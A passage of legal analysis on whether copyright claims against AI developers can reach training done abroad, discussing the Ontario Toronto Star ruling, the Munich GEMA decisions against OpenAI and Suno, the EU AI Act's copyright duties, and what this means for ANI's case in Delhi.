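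OpenAI argued that the court could not hear claims outside the reach of Canada's Copyright Act. The judge replied that the Act's reach had nothing to do with the court's power to hear a dispute. Sookman (2025), in *OpenAI Toronto Star jurisdiction decision*, stresses that she left the territorial question open and that OpenAI can raise it later. ANI's supporters therefore cannot cite her decision as a ruling that Canadian copyright law governs training in the United States. *Canadian Courts Have Jurisdiction to Address Misappropriation by AI Companies* (2025), from a law firm's website, presents the ruling as a precedent for AI accountability. That description is fair if accountability means only that AI companies must appear in court.

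She found three connections with Ontario. One was that OpenAI carried on business there. It had crawled at least some Canadian websites, used their content to develop its models, offered and advertised its services to people in Ontario, and held trade marks there. She relied on *Equustek* for this finding. In that case, courts in British Columbia had found jurisdiction over Google on similar grounds, although Google had no servers or staff in the province. Another was that parties had made contracts in Ontario that related to the dispute.

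The remaining connection was that OpenAI had arguably infringed copyright in Ontario. The publishers alleged that it had scraped websites hosted in Ontario or elsewhere in Canada, sent the data abroad and used it to build models that it then sold to Canadians. Justice Bansal described a very similar chain of events eight months later. But the Ontario judge was deciding only whether the publishers had a "good arguable case", a low standard that she applied to their allegations rather than proven facts.

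Here she applied the real and substantial connection test from the SOCAN case. Sookman objects that the test was made for communicating works to the public, and that Canadian courts have since refused to apply it to the reproduction right. He cites *Sirius Canada v. CMRRA/SODRAC* (2010), about satellite radio, and *Maier Estate v. Bulger* (2024). According to Sookman, these decisions consider only where someone fixes a copy in material form, so copying onto a server outside Canada does not infringe Canadian copyright, wherever the source copy is.

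If Sookman is right, even Canada, which has the most flexible test, would not apply it to the training claim. A crawler in Iowa that saved an article from a server in Toronto would make its copy in Iowa, and the Canadian Act would not cover it. This is probably the most direct foreign authority for OpenAI's position, because it concerns the same right and rejects the argument that a domestic source is enough for the Act to apply. An Indian court could still decide otherwise under its own statute, but it would need to explain why the source matters for copying when the Canadian courts think it does not.

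Sookman also doubts the finding that OpenAI carried on business in Ontario, because the Supreme Court of Canada has said in later cases that this requires a physical presence. That criticism matters less in Delhi, where ANI can sue at its own place of business.

The Canadian publishers' contract claim may interest ANI more, because such a claim could survive even if a copyright claim failed on territorial grounds. The publishers say their websites' terms of use prohibited the scraping, and the judge thought it arguable that those terms bound OpenAI. Whether a company breached such terms does not depend on where it stored the copies. ANI's training and output claims, however, are both for copyright infringement.

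ANI would not easily win a claim based on its website's terms. Sookman points out that the judge did not ask whether OpenAI knew of the terms, or how an automated crawler could accept them. In a 2016 case, a Canadian court refused to enforce a news service's terms because the publisher had not brought them to its subscriber's attention. ANI would face the same questions, and it would also have to show that its terms covered crawling at the time OpenAI, or whoever collected the articles, visited the site.

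OpenAI has appealed against the Ontario ruling, as Smart & Biggar's *Top five 2025 trends in Canadian copyright law* notes. No decision on the appeal appears to have been reported.

### Song lyrics inside the model

Four days after the Ontario ruling, the Munich Regional Court I (LG München I) decided a case brought by GEMA, the German collecting society, against two OpenAI companies, one in Ireland and one in the United States. GEMA complained that ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. It won on copyright, but the court dismissed its claim that ChatGPT had wrongly attributed garbled lyrics to the songwriters.

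GEMA challenged what it said were copies of lyrics inside two finished models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and in their answers. It did not challenge the copies OpenAI had made when assembling its training data. According to the judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), OpenAI accepted that the lyrics had been in its training data but denied that the models had stored them.

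GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the words of a named song were, and it reproduced recognisable lyrics. They had turned web search off in the custom versions of the chatbot that they used. OpenAI said that the lawyers had provoked these answers. To demonstrate how a user can steer a chatbot, it set the model thirteen small word puzzles whose answers, joined together, produced lines from two of the songs. The judges thought this only showed how little steering GEMA's lawyers had needed. The court found that the models had memorised the lyrics, because they were too long and complex for chance to explain the match.

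The court then held that memorisation is reproduction. The reproduction right in EU law covers copies made by any means and in any form, and the court saw no reason to require a separate file containing the lyrics. An MP3 is still a copy of a recording even though it discards part of it, and a model's weights could likewise hold lyrics as probabilities spread through the model. The court relied on users being able to retrieve the lyrics.

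The court also refused OpenAI the EU exception for text and data mining, which allows people to copy works so that computers can analyse them. In the court's view, the exception covers copies made to prepare the training data but not copies that stay in the model, because nobody needs those for further analysis.

#### Why German law applied

The court applied German law under Article 8(1) of the EU's Rome II Regulation, which applies to intellectual property claims the law of the country for which the owner claims protection. GEMA had claimed protection for Germany. The court dealt with the point in one paragraph and did not discuss where the training had taken place.

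Choosing German law did not by itself show that anything had happened in Germany. The court noted in its judgment that OpenAI provided its models from servers at several places in the European Economic Area, including one in Germany, but did not say that the result depended on this. Peterka & Partners, a law firm writing before the full judgment was published, thought the court had probably relied on what the model contained and on its availability in Germany, since relying on the act of training would have pointed to American law.

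That reading is sensible, but it depends on a step the judgment does not state, which is that installing a model on a German server makes another copy of everything in it. The court described memorisation as copying during training. If OpenAI trained the models in America, the first copy of the lyrics inside them was made there, normally beyond the reach of German law. Hogan Lovells summarises the order as forbidding OpenAI to store the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany, which would fit this explanation. However, the order itself forbids OpenAI to reproduce the lyrics in language models and mentions no place.

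With that step added, a finding of memorisation means that each installation of the model is a new act that local law can cover. OpenAI could therefore prove that all of its training took place in Iowa and still not have answered the claim.

The Munich and London courts reached opposite results in the same month, but on different facts. In London, the judge found that Stable Diffusion did not contain Getty's photographs, and Getty argued that the model could infringe without containing them. In Munich, GEMA proved that GPT-4o could reproduce its lyrics. The two courts may also disagree about the law, because the English judge might not accept that probabilities spread through a model amount to storing a text. No English court has yet had to decide whether a model that plainly reproduces a text also stores it.

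OpenAI's appeal is before the Munich Higher Regional Court. The Court of Justice of the European Union is also considering memorisation in *Like Company v. Google*, a Hungarian news publisher's case about Google's Gemini chatbot. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* reported that the court's Advocate General was due to give an opinion in September 2026. The Court of Justice's ruling would bind the German courts on what counts as reproduction under EU law.

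### American law in a Munich court

The same Munich chamber considered training abroad more directly on 31 July 2026, in GEMA's case against Suno. The case concerned the music of six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". Suno, an American company, admitted taking the songs from YouTube with software that turns a stream into a permanent file. It had trained its models in the United States but kept versions of them on German servers.

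The court applied German law to the models on the German servers. It found that they had memorised the songs and that storing them there infringed the reproduction right. It applied American law to the copies Suno had made in America during training, a choice that Reed Smith attributes to the principle of territoriality.

Suno argued that this training was fair use. The judges considered the point themselves rather than leaving it to an American court or an expert. They distinguished *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which the developers had won on training, because nobody had shown in those cases that the outputs closely resembled the works. Suno's outputs did, and the court thought its service competed with the original songs. The judgment of LG München I (2026) forbids Suno to copy the songs in the United States to train a music model. Each breach could cost Suno up to €250,000.

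Suno's liability for the American training arose under American law, so the case is no precedent for applying one country's statute to copying in another. Bristows calls it the first European ruling that training conducted wholly outside the EU can lead to German copyright liability, but that description is imprecise.

The Munich judgment is at odds with Justice Bansal's ruling of a week earlier. He was "not inclined to separate" the training from the answers, and so left both under the Indian Act. The Munich judges heard a dispute covering the same range of events, from copying in America to outputs in Germany, and applied to each act the law of the country where it happened. They had jurisdiction over the American part under a special rule for collecting societies, which ANI could not use. But their method of choosing the law does not depend on that rule, and a Delhi judge could follow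 it.

The injunction may worry developers more than the choice of law. A court that has jurisdiction over a company can sometimes order it to change what it does abroad, and a company with customers in the court's country has reason to obey. If a Delhi court accepted a claim under American law, it would also have to decide whether to issue such an order. The Suno judgment is still open to appeal.

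### A condition of selling in Europe

The EU's AI Act addresses foreign training through a duty that does not depend on whether the training infringed copyright. Article 53(1)(c) requires providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the models behind ChatGPT, to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. In particular, the policy must cover how the provider will identify and respect reservations of rights by owners who do not want their works mined.

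These reservations are part of the text and data mining exception, which lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for computer analysis unless the owner has opted out. For material on the web, the opt-out must be machine-readable. Many publishers use robots.txt, a file that lists the pages crawlers should not visit. An American developer that offers its model in Europe therefore needs a system for finding and obeying these opt-outs.

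Recital 106, part of the explanatory text at the start of the Act, says that a provider selling in the EU should meet this duty "regardless of the jurisdiction in which the copyright-relevant acts" behind the training took place. The stated aim is fair competition, since a company could otherwise train under weaker copyright rules elsewhere and gain an advantage over companies that followed the EU's.

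Some copyright scholars regard Recital 106 of the EU AI Act as a disguised extraterritorial application of EU copyright law. They argue that this law does not govern copying in Iowa, so a developer that ignores a French newspaper's opt-out there has not broken it. The policy "to comply with Union law on copyright" that Article 53 requires would therefore not have to cover that copying. On this view, Recital 106 would add a duty that Article 53 does not contain, and recitals have no binding force of their own.

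The reply to the critics is that the duty in Article 53(1)(c) applies only to developers that sell their models in Europe, and others can train as they like. The EU sets similar conditions for many products. For example, it restricts the sale of cosmetics tested on animals, even if the tests took place in another country, and no one treats the foreign laboratory as European territory. On the critics' reading, the duty would also have very little effect on American and Chinese developers, who train most of the leading models.

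The second view is better on the law. The Act does not make a copy made in Iowa an infringement or entitle the newspaper to damages for it. But the critics have a point about the practical effect. Training a large model is so expensive that few developers would train one version for Europe and another for everyone else, so a company that wants European customers may follow European opt-outs wherever it trains.

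The European Commission enforces the duty through its AI Office. The duty has applied since August 2025, and in August 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model or order it withdrawn from the market. Models on sale before August 2025, including GPT-4o, have until August 2027 to comply. Under Recital 108, the AI Office should check whether a provider has met its obligations without examining the training data work by work.

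A copyright owner still has to sue under copyright law. In the Suno case, the Munich court held that meeting the EU AI Act's transparency duties is no defence to infringement. Breaching the Act probably doesn't establish infringement either, so a developer with no copyright policy would owe the Commission a fine but wouldn't necessarily owe a publisher anything.

ANI might benefit indirectly from the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models. OpenAI has signed the code, whose copyright chapter commits it to obey robots.txt and to give copyright owners a contact for complaints. If OpenAI follows the same crawling policy everywhere, it would also respect an Indian publisher's opt-out. That would help with future articles but not with those already in OpenAI's training data.

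### Which of these connections ANI can show

The connections to India that ANI can prove most easily are the least useful to its training claim. In Ontario, OpenAI's business in the province helped give the court jurisdiction. ANI has pleaded similar facts in Delhi, including subscriptions and advertising, but it does not need them for jurisdiction, and they do not show that OpenAI copied anything in India.

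The EU uses sale in the country as the connection, which is just as easy to prove because OpenAI openly sells ChatGPT to Indians. But no Indian statute imposes a copyright duty on sellers of AI models, though the proposed licensing scheme might.

A copy inside the model would help ANI more, and ANI has made part of that case by alleging that OpenAI's models memorise what they process. The Munich court found that GPT-4o, which is at issue in ANI's suit, had memorised nine song lyrics. That finding does not extend to news reports, and a model is more likely to memorise lyrics because they appear on many more websites than a routine agency story does.

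ANI has also not yet properly tested what GPT-4o memorised, because the fourteen articles in its complaint appeared after the model's training data ended. Using GEMA's method as a guide, ANI could instead turn off web search, ask in plain words for the text of widely republished reports from before April 2024, and record how often the model reproduced it correctly.

Even if the model reproduced the article word for word, that would prove only that the model contains it. To complete the argument, ANI would also have to show that OpenAI had installed the model in India, as it had in Germany, and nothing reported about the case suggests that ANI has pleaded this.

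Proof that OpenAI copied the articles in India would help ANI most. Getty spent more than two years looking for that kind of evidence in England and gave up. Justice Bansal found that ANI's written claim contained no facts to support infringement through training. The Canadian publishers made a more specific allegation, that OpenAI had scraped sites hosted in Canada. If ANI's own server was in India, it could seek permission to add a similar allegation to its claim.

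In its Munich defence, OpenAI said that Common Crawl, the public web archive, was the main collector of its training data, and that the pages containing the lyrics had not blocked Common Crawl's crawler. If OpenAI obtained ANI's older articles the same way, it copied them from the archive in Virginia, and the evidence ANI most needs may not exist.
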